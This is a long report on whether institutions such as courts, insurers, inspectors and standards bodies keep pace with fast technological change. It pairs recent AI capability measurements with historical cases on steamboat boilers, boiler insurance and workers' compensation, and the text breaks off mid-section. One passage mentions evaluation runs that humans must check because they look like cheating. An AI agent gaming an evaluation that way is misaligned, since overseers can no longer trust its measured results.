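# Which institutions kept up with faster technological change, which broke, and which could keep up with AI

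## What it means for an institution to keep up with technology

When a new technology spreads, existing institutions have to deal with its effects on people. Courts decide who pays for injuries, insurers price the risk, agencies write rules and send inspectors, engineers agree on specifications, and workers and firms adjust to new prices and wages. Writers have long argued that these institutions fall behind when technology changes quickly. This is usually called the pacing problem, the claim that law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern.

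Artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from an international panel of experts, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule can become outdated in that time. For instance, some current rules require extra precautions for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can get better results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

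Societies cope with technological change mainly through five mechanisms. Markets adjust through prices. When a machine makes a skill cheap, wages for that skill fall, and people move to other work or retrain. Courts act after someone is harmed. The injured person sues, and if the law makes the manufacturer liable, meaning it must pay for the harm, other manufacturers have a reason to take care. Insurers collect premiums from many people who face a risk and pay the few who suffer the loss, and they can require precautions as a condition of cover. Standards bodies, which are mostly committees of engineers and firms, agree on technical specifications that let products fit together or show that they meet a safety level. The fifth mechanism is delegation. A legislature or court can delegate a decision to a specialised agency, as the US Congress did with boiler inspection in the Steamboat Act of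 1852, and an agency can delegate it to a private body.

### How fast AI is changing

The best-known gauge of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) on the same tasks. METR fits a curve that estimates the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it works alone.

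Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). On 20 November 2026, a METR team published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and the newest models can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The horizon grew a little more than threefold a year at the older pace and grows about tenfold a year at the newer one.

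The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. When METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, none of the designs was good enough. Faisal cites a calculation by the author Ramez Naam, based on Google's and OpenAI's internal data, that the horizon for real tasks at 80% reliability is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The trend is therefore steep and fairly certain for work that a computer can check, but much less certain for the messier work that courts and agencies handle.

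Another measure, pretraining loss, points the same way. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before its developers train it further to be useful, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models and reports that their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The data come from one company's models, scored on one set of its own code, and the faster decline covers less than a year.

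AI may be part of the reason for the speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 once METR included models from other laboratories.

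Whether AI progress can feed on itself matters a good deal to an institution planning a reform. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

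METR's own work shows where an institution of this sort spends its time. The thousand or so runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but they take at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check the runs that look like cheating. By May 2026 METR was also warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its task set had too few long tasks. Checking a suspicious run is a human-speed step, meaning one that has to wait for a person to read, inspect, judge, negotiate or retrain. Every mechanism described above has at least one such step.

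### The idea that institutions lag, and its critics

In the classic account of this problem, *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools and machines change first, and the laws, customs and beliefs people have built around them adjust later. He called the delay cultural lag. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Machinery injured workers for decades before American states replaced the old rules on employers' liability with compensation schemes.

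David Collingridge described the delay as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society could still steer it easily, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. I think AI also adds a serious problem for any regulator, because waiting may teach them less than it would in Collingridge's account. If the systems change every few months, much of the evidence that comes in describes systems that developers have already replaced.

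In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in genetics, robotics, nanotechnology and neuroscience. He argued that technology had sped up while government oversight had slowed down, because procedure and inertia made it harder for agencies to revise their own rules.

Critics have attacked this story from several sides. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the image of a race treats law and technology as two things, each at some measurable stage of progress. She finds four separate problems behind the complaint that law lags:

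- People may want a new law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity.
- Nobody may know how an existing rule applies. Lawyers once asked whether data in a computer counted as "writing" under statutes that required a written document.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little, because its authors never had the new activity in mind.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

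Many inventions raise none of these. Her example is the electric can opener, which required no change in the law. Her distinctions are useful in practice because a court can settle an uncertain rule in a single judgment, while a ban usually needs a legislature. She also doubts that careful drafting can future-proof a statute, and looks instead to how agencies, courts and law reform bodies work together.

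Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, objects on political grounds to the idea that technology runs ahead under its own power and law can only follow. She argues that it gives legislators an excuse for doing nothing and obscures the choices of the people who build the technology. A recent proposal in AI gives her some support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt "common limits" on capability and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal is voluntary and may come to nothing, but it assumes that developers can choose their pace, so they could also help close the gap between technology and law by slowing down.

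Dickinson (2026) dissents most sharply in *Law Proofing the Future*, where he argues that legislators already do too much. He says that since the printing press, people have met new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting statutes are brittle and tend to protect established firms. For example, after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor of the large platforms, stopped operating in the state. Dickinson would rely instead on the common law, the general rules on injury, contract and property that judges develop case by case, since a rule against fraud applies whatever technology the fraudster uses.

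This argument is persuasive against narrow statutes that name a technology. Many such statutes have been proposed, and Dickinson points to a tracker that lists over 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress. The argument is less persuasive about speed, because a court usually acts after the injury, one lawsuit at a time, and the victim needs to find a defendant who can pay. A general rule may fit a new machine perfectly but still be applied years too late for the people the machine hurts in the meantime.

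### Absorbing and breaking

An institution keeps up with a technology, or absorbs it, if it still does its job at tolerable cost and error as the technology spreads, whether or not it reforms. This test does not depend on how modern the law looks. An institution breaks if it stops doing its job, so that people replace, bypass or suspend it, or it ends up with a backlog it cannot clear. People can disagree about what is tolerable. For example, an office can keep its queue short by examining each case less carefully. Whether it has absorbed the load then depends on how many mistakes it makes and who they harm.

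Institutions can break in at least four ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. The simplest problem is volume, when cases arrive faster than people can decide them. This may be happening now in courts that receive AI-written filings.

An institution with plenty of staff can still fail to deal with an unfamiliar kind of harm, because an inspector does not know what to look for or a judge has no settled rule that fits. Bengio and colleagues see some of this problem in liability for AI, and more judges would do little to solve it. Victims can already sue, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user.

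Losses can also be too large for whoever promised to pay them. An insurer can plan for many modest claims that arrive independently. It is much harder to plan for tail risk, a rare loss so large that past claims are a poor guide to its size or frequency. AI could produce such losses because a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, as Bengio and colleagues point out. One fault could therefore affect all of these applications at once, along with a large share of an insurer's customers.

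Finally, an institution can be captured, meaning that the party it regulates comes to steer it. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture is hard to spot from outside because a captured agency may have no backlog. One way an agency can be captured is by depending on the regulated firm for information. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment of its research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and still published its main conclusions, so this was not capture. But a government agency that relied on the same access would be in a weak position to contradict the company.

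### Why delay arrives suddenly

Volume is the easiest of the four to measure. The two quantities that matter are throughput, the number of cases an institution can finish in a given time, and latency, the time one case takes from start to finish. Latency does not rise in proportion to the load.

Take an office that can decide 100 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one at a time, the work on each takes a random amount of time, and nobody gives up waiting. The average time a case spends in the office, waiting included, is then

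average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per week. Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of undecided cases.

| New cases per week | Spare capacity per week | Average time in the office | Average undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 week | 99 |
| 105 | none | rises without limit | grows by 5 a week |

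Cases arrive in bunches, so some wait even when the office has spare capacity. The office needs that spare capacity to clear one bunch before the next arrives. If it can handle 100 cases a week, going from 80 to 99 adds less than a quarter to the load but makes the average case take twenty times as long. Past 100, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average. These are long-run averages, and an office near its limit takes a long time to reach them, so for a while cases take less time than they eventually will.

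When caseloads are growing, an office has less warning before it falls behind. Suppose an office receives 50 cases a week, and that number doubles every year. After eight months it receives 80 a week, and the average case still takes only about two hours. Four months later it receives 100, the most it can decide in a week. After another year it receives 200, and about 2,300 undecided cases have piled up, which is 23 weeks of work. If the office then doubles its staff, it can briefly keep up with new cases, but it has no capacity left for the backlog, and the number of new cases is still growing.

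The model omits ways that real offices can cope with more cases, such as charging fees, turning cases away, separating urgent cases from trivial ones or letting software do part of the reading. Also, no one has shown that caseloads will grow as fast as METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task AI can do and doesn't directly measure how many complaints or applications people will file with AI's help.

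### How far ten cases can go

The ten cases below range from steamboat boilers to software flaws that AI finds. They can be compared on four points: which step was slow, how fast the load on it grew, how many years passed between the first visible strain and a working remedy, and what the remedy cost or what was given up for it.

The cases in this report are mostly American and well documented. They were chosen to cover all five mechanisms rather than sampled at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how often institutions fail. Disasters and backlogs produce inquiries, statistics and court records, while institutions that cope without trouble leave few records, so breakdowns are easier to find. A country with national accident insurance, or one whose courts play a smaller part in regulating industry, might also have been slow at a different step in responding to the same technology.

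## Steam boilers: inspectors, insurers and an engineering code

The first major boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on the *Washington* in 1816 (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and “The Democracy”*). Steamboats were then spreading along the western rivers, as Americans called the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, put traffic there at 50 million person-miles in 1825 and just over 2 billion in 1852 (a person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile). The boats' tonnage, a better guide to the number of boilers that would have needed inspection, grew fourteenfold over the same period, doubling about every seven years.

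### Why boilers burst

A western river boat got its steam from a row of iron cylinders, typically 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a fire at one end and two flues running through the water inside. Steam pressure stretches the shell of such a boiler. In a thin cylinder,

stress in the metal = pressure × radius / thickness

so a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate, run at 110 pounds per square inch (psi), puts about 9,200 psi on the iron. The boiler bursts when the iron can't carry that load. Either the pressure is too high, or rust, poor metal or overheating has weakened the shell.

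Overheating explains why most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. Captains kept steam up while they loaded, because raising it again took time. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water boiled down and left metal exposed to the fire. The "doctor pump" could feed the boilers while the boat stood still, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

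Steamboat engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months, knew that explosions were linked to low water but did not know why. One popular theory was that water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that water injected into a very hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure.

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians regard this as the first federal research grant, with a budget of $1,500. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran twelve research projects and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions, and they found that injecting water lowered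 the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. They also showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. This finding mattered most for regulation, because it meant a weak boiler was dangerous at its everyday pressure and an inspector could look for the weakness in advance.

Bache's team sent Congress its results with a draft law that would have required a water-pressure test at three times the working pressure and a minimum thickness of plate. Congress left out almost all of this when it first legislated, two years later. Few people on the rivers read the report, since the Institute printed only 500 copies outside its own journal. It circulated more widely only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

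### The 1838 Act

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Three months later Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation. A boat's owner applied to the local federal judge, who appointed an inspector. Every six months the inspector examined the boilers, certified whether in his opinion they were "sound and fit for use", and collected $5 from the owner. Congress set no test, no pressure limit and no standard for the iron.

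Inspectors competed for the fees, and one who often refused certificates would soon have had no customers. As Mashaw explains, the owner of a boat that travelled through several judicial districts could choose the most lenient inspector on its route. The judges who appointed the inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the men they chose. Even an honest inspector could only examine the boiler by eye, which revealed little about its strength.

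For the rest, Congress relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. A crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. But few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to be worth suing. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries would not treat ordinary carelessness as manslaughter. Private insurers did not make up for this, because by 1842 they had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions.

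The Act also contained a technical mistake. It required iron rods or chains in place of the hemp ropes that connected the wheel to the rudder, because rope could burn or break. The iron made boats much harder to steer, and Congress took five years to drop the rule.

### The 1852 Act

The Steamboat Act of 30 August 1852 replaced the inspector's opinion with a procedure:

1. Before a boiler went into service, and every year afterwards, an inspector filled it with water and pumped it up to a pressure above its working limit. For high-pressure boilers the ratio was 165 to 110, or one and a half times. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails such a test splits or leaks and does not explode.
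2. The highest working pressure was 110 psi for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch plate. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard.
3. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with their name and the quality of the iron.
4. Inspectors could put one safety valve entirely beyond the crew's control, which in practice meant a locked case. Anyone who weighted or blocked a valve to get more pressure faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.
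5. The crew had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, whether or not the boat was moving.
6. Local inspectors examined engineers and pilots, licensed them for a year at a time, and could revoke the licence for negligence.
7. Nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed, heard appeals and met at least once a year to write rules.

Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the size of the boat, but they now paid the customs collector. The inspectors drew salaries from the Treasury and lost their jobs if they took any other fee. If one board rejected a boat, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the fault.

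The supervising inspectors first met on 27 October 1852, and within a week they had approved the certificates and licences and written initial rules for inspection and navigation. They later tied permitted pressure to boiler diameter in more detail than the Act did, and banned equipment that failed their trials. In 1853 they began proposing amendments to the Act, including one to cover the ferries and tugs it exempted, and by 1860 Congress had passed none of them. Delegation therefore cut the time needed to change a technical rule from years to weeks or months, but only within the limits that Congress had already set.

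The system had other problems. The board complained that some local inspectors were paid too little to keep competent people in the job. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), the Treasury got the Evans safety guard, an automatic warning mechanism, installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The guard worked badly, engineers resented losing control of their machinery to it, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Licensing also gave pilots a way to limit competition. Mark Twain, a former pilot, wrote that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so the pilots' association could shut out newcomers once every licensed pilot had joined.

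### How much safer the rivers became

The government reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the first five years under the Act, against 1,571 in the five years before it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. If they had exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths actually fell from roughly 800 to 315, or by about 60% rather than 80%.

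Langlois and colleagues had better data. They took a series of explosions and deaths from 1825 to 1860 that Denault, one of the three, had corrected against directories of ships and losses, and divided it by traffic. They then modelled the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles using a time trend, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and a marker for the years from 1853 onwards. The coefficient on that marker was −1.049, which means the explosion rate was about 65% lower than the other factors would predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). With only 36 yearly observations, the estimate is imprecise, and its t-statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 34% to 81% for the reduction.

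They also fitted the model to the years before the Act and used it to predict what would have happened without the change.

| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Predicted without the Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 | −77% |
| 1854 | 4.8 | 8.1 | −41% |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 | −61% |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 | −80% |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 | −75% |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 | −68% |
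| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 | −48% |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 | −42% |

Multiplied by the traffic, these rates come to just under 50 explosions over the eight years, where the model predicts about 130.

The predicted column also falls steeply, which is the paper's main argument against the usual story of an unregulated industry out of control. Explosions had already dropped from about 17 per billion person-miles in 1831–35 to about 8 in 1848–52. Craftsmen had been making better boilers, and ownership had become more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to train and watch the crew. If the predicted rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the 1853 level in about 1864. On this reading, the Act brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade, a large benefit when boats carried billions of person-miles.

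Something other than the Act could have caused the drop, since doctor pumps and clearer glass water gauges were spreading at about the same time and there is no comparison group of similar boats outside the law. But the marker had no significant effect when moved to 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect at 1854 or 1856 than at 1852, as one would expect if the Act was responsible. A test for a break in the whole relationship after 1851 was also positive. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.3, while its printed sums give about 3.9, but both are above the threshold of 2.7. The paper is a first draft, and the 65% estimate is best treated as rough.

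The paper's conclusion about the 1838 Act is less well supported. It reports that a marker for 1838 was never significant, but does not print that model. Yet in its data, explosions fell from an average of about 23 per billion person-miles in 1834–38 to about 10 in 1839–43. Certificates that only stated an opinion probably did not halve the rate. Fear of a manslaughter charge may have made some engineers more careful, at least until they learned how rarely prosecutors brought one.

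Scholars also disagree about which part of the 1852 Act worked. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the pressure test. Mashaw credits the permanent, salaried inspectors, who could license crews and write rules. He notes that the test was only half as severe as the Franklin Institute had proposed, and that the Act was technically cruder than French rules in force since 1823. The yearly data can't separate the effect of the test from that of the inspectors, because they were introduced together. Even with both in place, three boilers on the *Sultana* exploded north of Memphis in April 1865 and more than 1,500 people died, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) recounts in *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

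### An insurer that inspected

The steamboat inspectors had no authority over boilers in factories, mills and mines. According to Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance company, American boilers of all kinds were exploding at a rate of almost one every four days in the 1850s, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. In 1857 a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting to discuss practical science. They concluded that boilers exploded when the pressure exceeded what the metal could bear, and that regular inspection would prevent these explosions. In 1866 members of the group founded Hartford Steam Boiler, which sold inspection and insurance together.

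English firms combined boiler inspection with insurance before the company did, though it describes the combination as totally new. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch traces the combination to a Manchester association that began inspecting boilers in 1855 without insuring them. Another English company added an insurance policy in 1859.

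Fitch's example of an early policy shows why prevention paid. A factory with two boilers might insure them, its machinery and its buildings for $4,000 in total, at a premium of $40 a year, so one total loss would use up 100 years of its premiums. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of premium income, or $20 a year for this factory. Inspecting 200 such factories for a year would therefore cost $4,000, and the insurer would come out ahead if this prevented more than one total loss. The factory owner gained even more from prevention, because the policy would not have covered all the damage and lost business. Proposals to have insurers inspect AI companies rely on the same incentive.

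The insurer could also act without going to court. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* describes a standard clause that let any representative of the company suspend cover in writing as soon as he found a dangerous boiler. An owner who ignored the warning bore the risk alone.

The number of inspections grew enormously. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed an early monthly report of 180 visits and 332 boilers examined. In November 1889, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's journal, *The Locomotive*, inspectors visited 9,204 boilers and found 8,746 defects. They considered 681 defects dangerous and judged 36 boilers unfit for further use. Between 1906 and 1915 they found almost 1.7 million defects, about 11% of them dangerous. Most were ordinary problems such as scale, sediment, corrosion and leaking tubes.

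By 1937–41, American boiler insurers in Smith's data were spending 41.3% of their premiums on inspection, more than three times the 12.3% they paid out in losses. Fitch believed that cutting inspection would raise losses by more than it saved. The low losses fit that view but don't prove it, because owners who bought insurance may have looked after their boilers better anyway.

Voluntary insurance also missed many of the worst boilers. The journal's list of explosions for November 1889 includes three sawmills, a threshing engine, a brewery and a plantation engine. Fitch notes that sawmills had a high accident rate, partly because of poor care, and that most locomotive boilers were uninsured. The national record did not improve much. ASME counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. By the end of that decade, the country had about 100,000 boilers. Typical pressures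 rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

### From state rules to one code

*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), a reprint of the insurer's report, describes a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. According to ASME, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short set of requirements in 1906, and the state legislature endorsed them. The requirements limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and set specifications for rivets and safety plugs.

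Other states wrote their own rules, and a manufacturer that sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an advocate of uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a single code. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an engineer from the insurance industry. The committee could draw on the Hartford insurer's specifications, which boiler makers had adopted as a voluntary standard in 1889. The first edition is dated 1914, and ASME published it in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to the limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, an engineer who made boilers in Philadelphia, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control and trying to sabotage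 his company.

ASME could not enforce its code, so states had to adopt it. In 1919 their chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler that passed inspection in one state could be used in another. By 1924 the board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. Engineers and manufacturers helped write the rules, but someone else checked the boilers. That safeguard weakens when an agency lets a manufacturer certify its own product, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

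### Which steps were slow

| Remedy | Years after the first major explosion (1816) | What it cost or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1838 Act | 22 | About $15 a year per boat in fees, for certificates of little value |
| 1852 Act | 36 | About $56,000 a year in inspectors' salaries; ferries, tugs and boilers on land left out |
| Insurance with inspection | 50 | About half of premiums; owners who did not insure left out |
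| Massachusetts rules | 90 | Different rules in each state |
| ASME code | 98–99 | Manufacturers' freedom to choose designs and pressures |

On the rivers, most of the delay came from two steps that depended on how fast people acted. Finding the cause took 20 years, from the first major explosion to the Franklin Institute's report, although the experiments took only five. Congress then took 16 years to pass a law that used the results.

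Steamboat inspectors could keep up with visiting the boats. The 1852 Act provided two inspectors in each of 25 districts, and in 1856 they inspected 1,122 steamers, or about 45 for each pair. That is less than one a week, although the inspectors also had to examine thousands of engineers and pilots, and the busy ports had far more steamers than average. On land each visit cost more, because an inspector might travel a long way to see one small boiler. But every customer paid for the visits, so the insurer could still add inspectors as fast as it added customers.

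The written test scaled best. Judging by eye whether a boiler was fit for use took rare skill, and two inspectors could easily disagree, but an inspector with a pump, a gauge and a table of dimensions could test it at one and a half times its working pressure. Congress required the Treasury to supply instruments of uniform construction, so that inspectors in Pittsburgh and New Orleans would get the same result. The ASME code extended this approach to boiler design, so that manufacturers could build safety in before any inspector arrived.

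The test also lasted because boilers changed slowly. The western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so what Bache's team learned in 1836 still applied to the boats inspectors tested in 1853. AI developers replace their models within months, and there is still no agreed, simple overload test to show whether a model is safe to use. Even if an AI inspectorate hired staff as quickly as the boiler insurers did, it would have to repeat the slow work of learning how systems fail each time the design changed.

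## Workplace injuries: from lawsuits to compensation boards, and the asbestos claims

Boiler inspection prevented some accidents, but not all. In the United States around 1900, courts decided who paid when a worker lost a hand in a machine or died under a falling roof. Industrial accidents then killed about 35,000 people a year and injured about two million, according to a figure that Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) quote in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*. Over the next twenty years, most states replaced the lawsuit with workers' compensation, a form of insurance that pays an injured worker a set amount whoever was at fault.

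### Suing an employer

A worker who sued had to prove that the employer's negligence had caused the injury. Economists often put the test as a comparison, following the reasoning of the judge Learned Hand. An employer was negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × loss from the accident

Suppose an unguarded machine had a 5% chance each year of causing a $2,000 injury. The expected loss was $100 a year, so an employer who would not spend $50 a year on a guard was negligent.

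Even a negligent employer could avoid paying by using any of three defences. The economic historians Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, give examples of each:

- **Assumption of risk.** The worker knew the danger and took the job anyway. A steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably have received nothing.
- **Fellow servant.** Another worker caused the accident. A miner could not usually recover from the company if the roof fell because a coworker had propped it badly.
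- **Contributory negligence.** The worker's own carelessness played a part, as when a motorman took a turn too fast and hit a wall.

Economists have defended these rules by arguing that dangerous jobs paid higher wages, which workers could spend on insurance. But insurers sold individual workers little accident cover, because they could not tell who had the most dangerous jobs and feared that only those workers would buy it. Most families relied on savings, which an accident early in a man's career could easily exhaust.

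### One death under both systems

In 1916 a piece of slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine and fatally injured Jim Hurd, a miner who was helping another man move a track tie. *Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) describes his family's claim against the Stonega Coke and Coal Company. The claim was strong because the slate fell in an entryway, where the company was responsible for the roof. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000. After long negotiations the company paid $2,500, half to the widow and half to the infant children. Families who hired a lawyer usually gave up a quarter to a third of what they received.

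The family's income for the next few years depended on where the slate had fallen. If it had fallen where Hurd was cutting coal, Stonega could have blamed him or a coworker for failing to prop the roof. When the company's lawyers thought it was not liable, it paid nothing or settled for $100 or $200.

Virginia's workers' compensation law took effect on 1 January 1919. After that, the family of a man killed in an accident mainly had to show that it had happened at work. The company then owed $100 for the funeral and half of his weekly earnings, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks. A family could get at most $3,100 over nearly six years, which was worth about $2,700 at the time of death, assuming 5% interest.

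Hurd's family would have gained little from the new law. Consumer prices rose by more than half between 1916 and 1919, so the scheduled payments would probably have bought less than the settlement did. The law helped families with weaker cases, who would otherwise have received $200 or nothing.

Fishback and Kantor pooled surveys of fatal accidents from several states and found that 44.5% of families received nothing from the employer. The share ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois. Families who did receive something got about one year's earnings on average, while the dead man's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In a Pennsylvania sample from 1914, two-thirds of families had accident expenses greater than the employer's payment.

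Studies of the causes of accidents blamed the employer in 0.2% to 48% of cases, so a court that followed the negligence rule exactly would have left more than half of victims with nothing. The large number of unpaid families therefore does not show that courts misapplied the law. But such a court would also have compensated the other victims for close to their full loss, and this rarely happened. In three of four samples, fewer than 1% of families received more than four years' earnings. In the fourth, from Minnesota, about 9% did.

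Deciding who was at fault could go only as fast as the people doing it, and most families accepted a small sum to avoid it. They did so in large part because a final court decision could take four years, and a family that had lost its main income could not wait. Witnesses also often worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs if they testified. In Minnesota, 89% of fatal cases were settled without the courts. The law still influenced settlements. Stonega paid all 52 of the injured workers whose claims its lawyers thought it might lose, but only some of the 80 whose claims they thought it would win.

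### Why the number of cases grew

Unions first tried to make lawsuits easier for injured workers to win, and from about 1885 they pressed state legislatures to limit the three defences. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that seven states had such laws for workers outside the railways in 1900, and 23 had them by 1911. It also reports that the number of workplace accident cases reaching state supreme courts, again excluding railways, rose from 154 a year to 490 over the same period. The number doubled about every six and a half years, close to the rate at which steamboat tonnage had grown before 1852.

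Accidents did not triple along with the court cases. The risk of a fatal accident in coal mining rose by about 20% between the 1890s and the 1900s, and on the railways it seems to have fallen. Employment did shift towards dangerous industries, but Fishback and Kantor attribute the growth in cases mainly to uncertainty. Changing rules make it harder to predict what a court will do, which gives at least one side more reason to fight instead of settling.

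This happened quickly in Washington state. In 1902 its supreme court ruled that an employer who had broken the law by leaving a machine unguarded could not claim that the worker had assumed the risk. Employers won a friendlier statute in 1905 that required only "reasonable" safeguards, but the court interpreted this to mean every safeguard necessary to prevent the accident. The number of accident cases before the court rose from six in 1904 to 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. By then, insurance for a new plant with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from $0.45.

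Nationally, premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance grew about three and a half times between 1900 and 1911, after inflation, partly because employers bought more cover. Insurers paid injured workers only 25% to 40% of what they collected in liability premiums, and the rest went to litigation, administration and profit.

### How the states changed over

Employers and workers needed a legislature to set up a better system than lawsuits. Many employers tried to have workers give up the right to sue in return for guaranteed benefits, but courts generally refused to enforce such contracts if the worker had signed before the accident. Twenty-eight states wrote that refusal into statute to stop workers from giving up their rights for too little.

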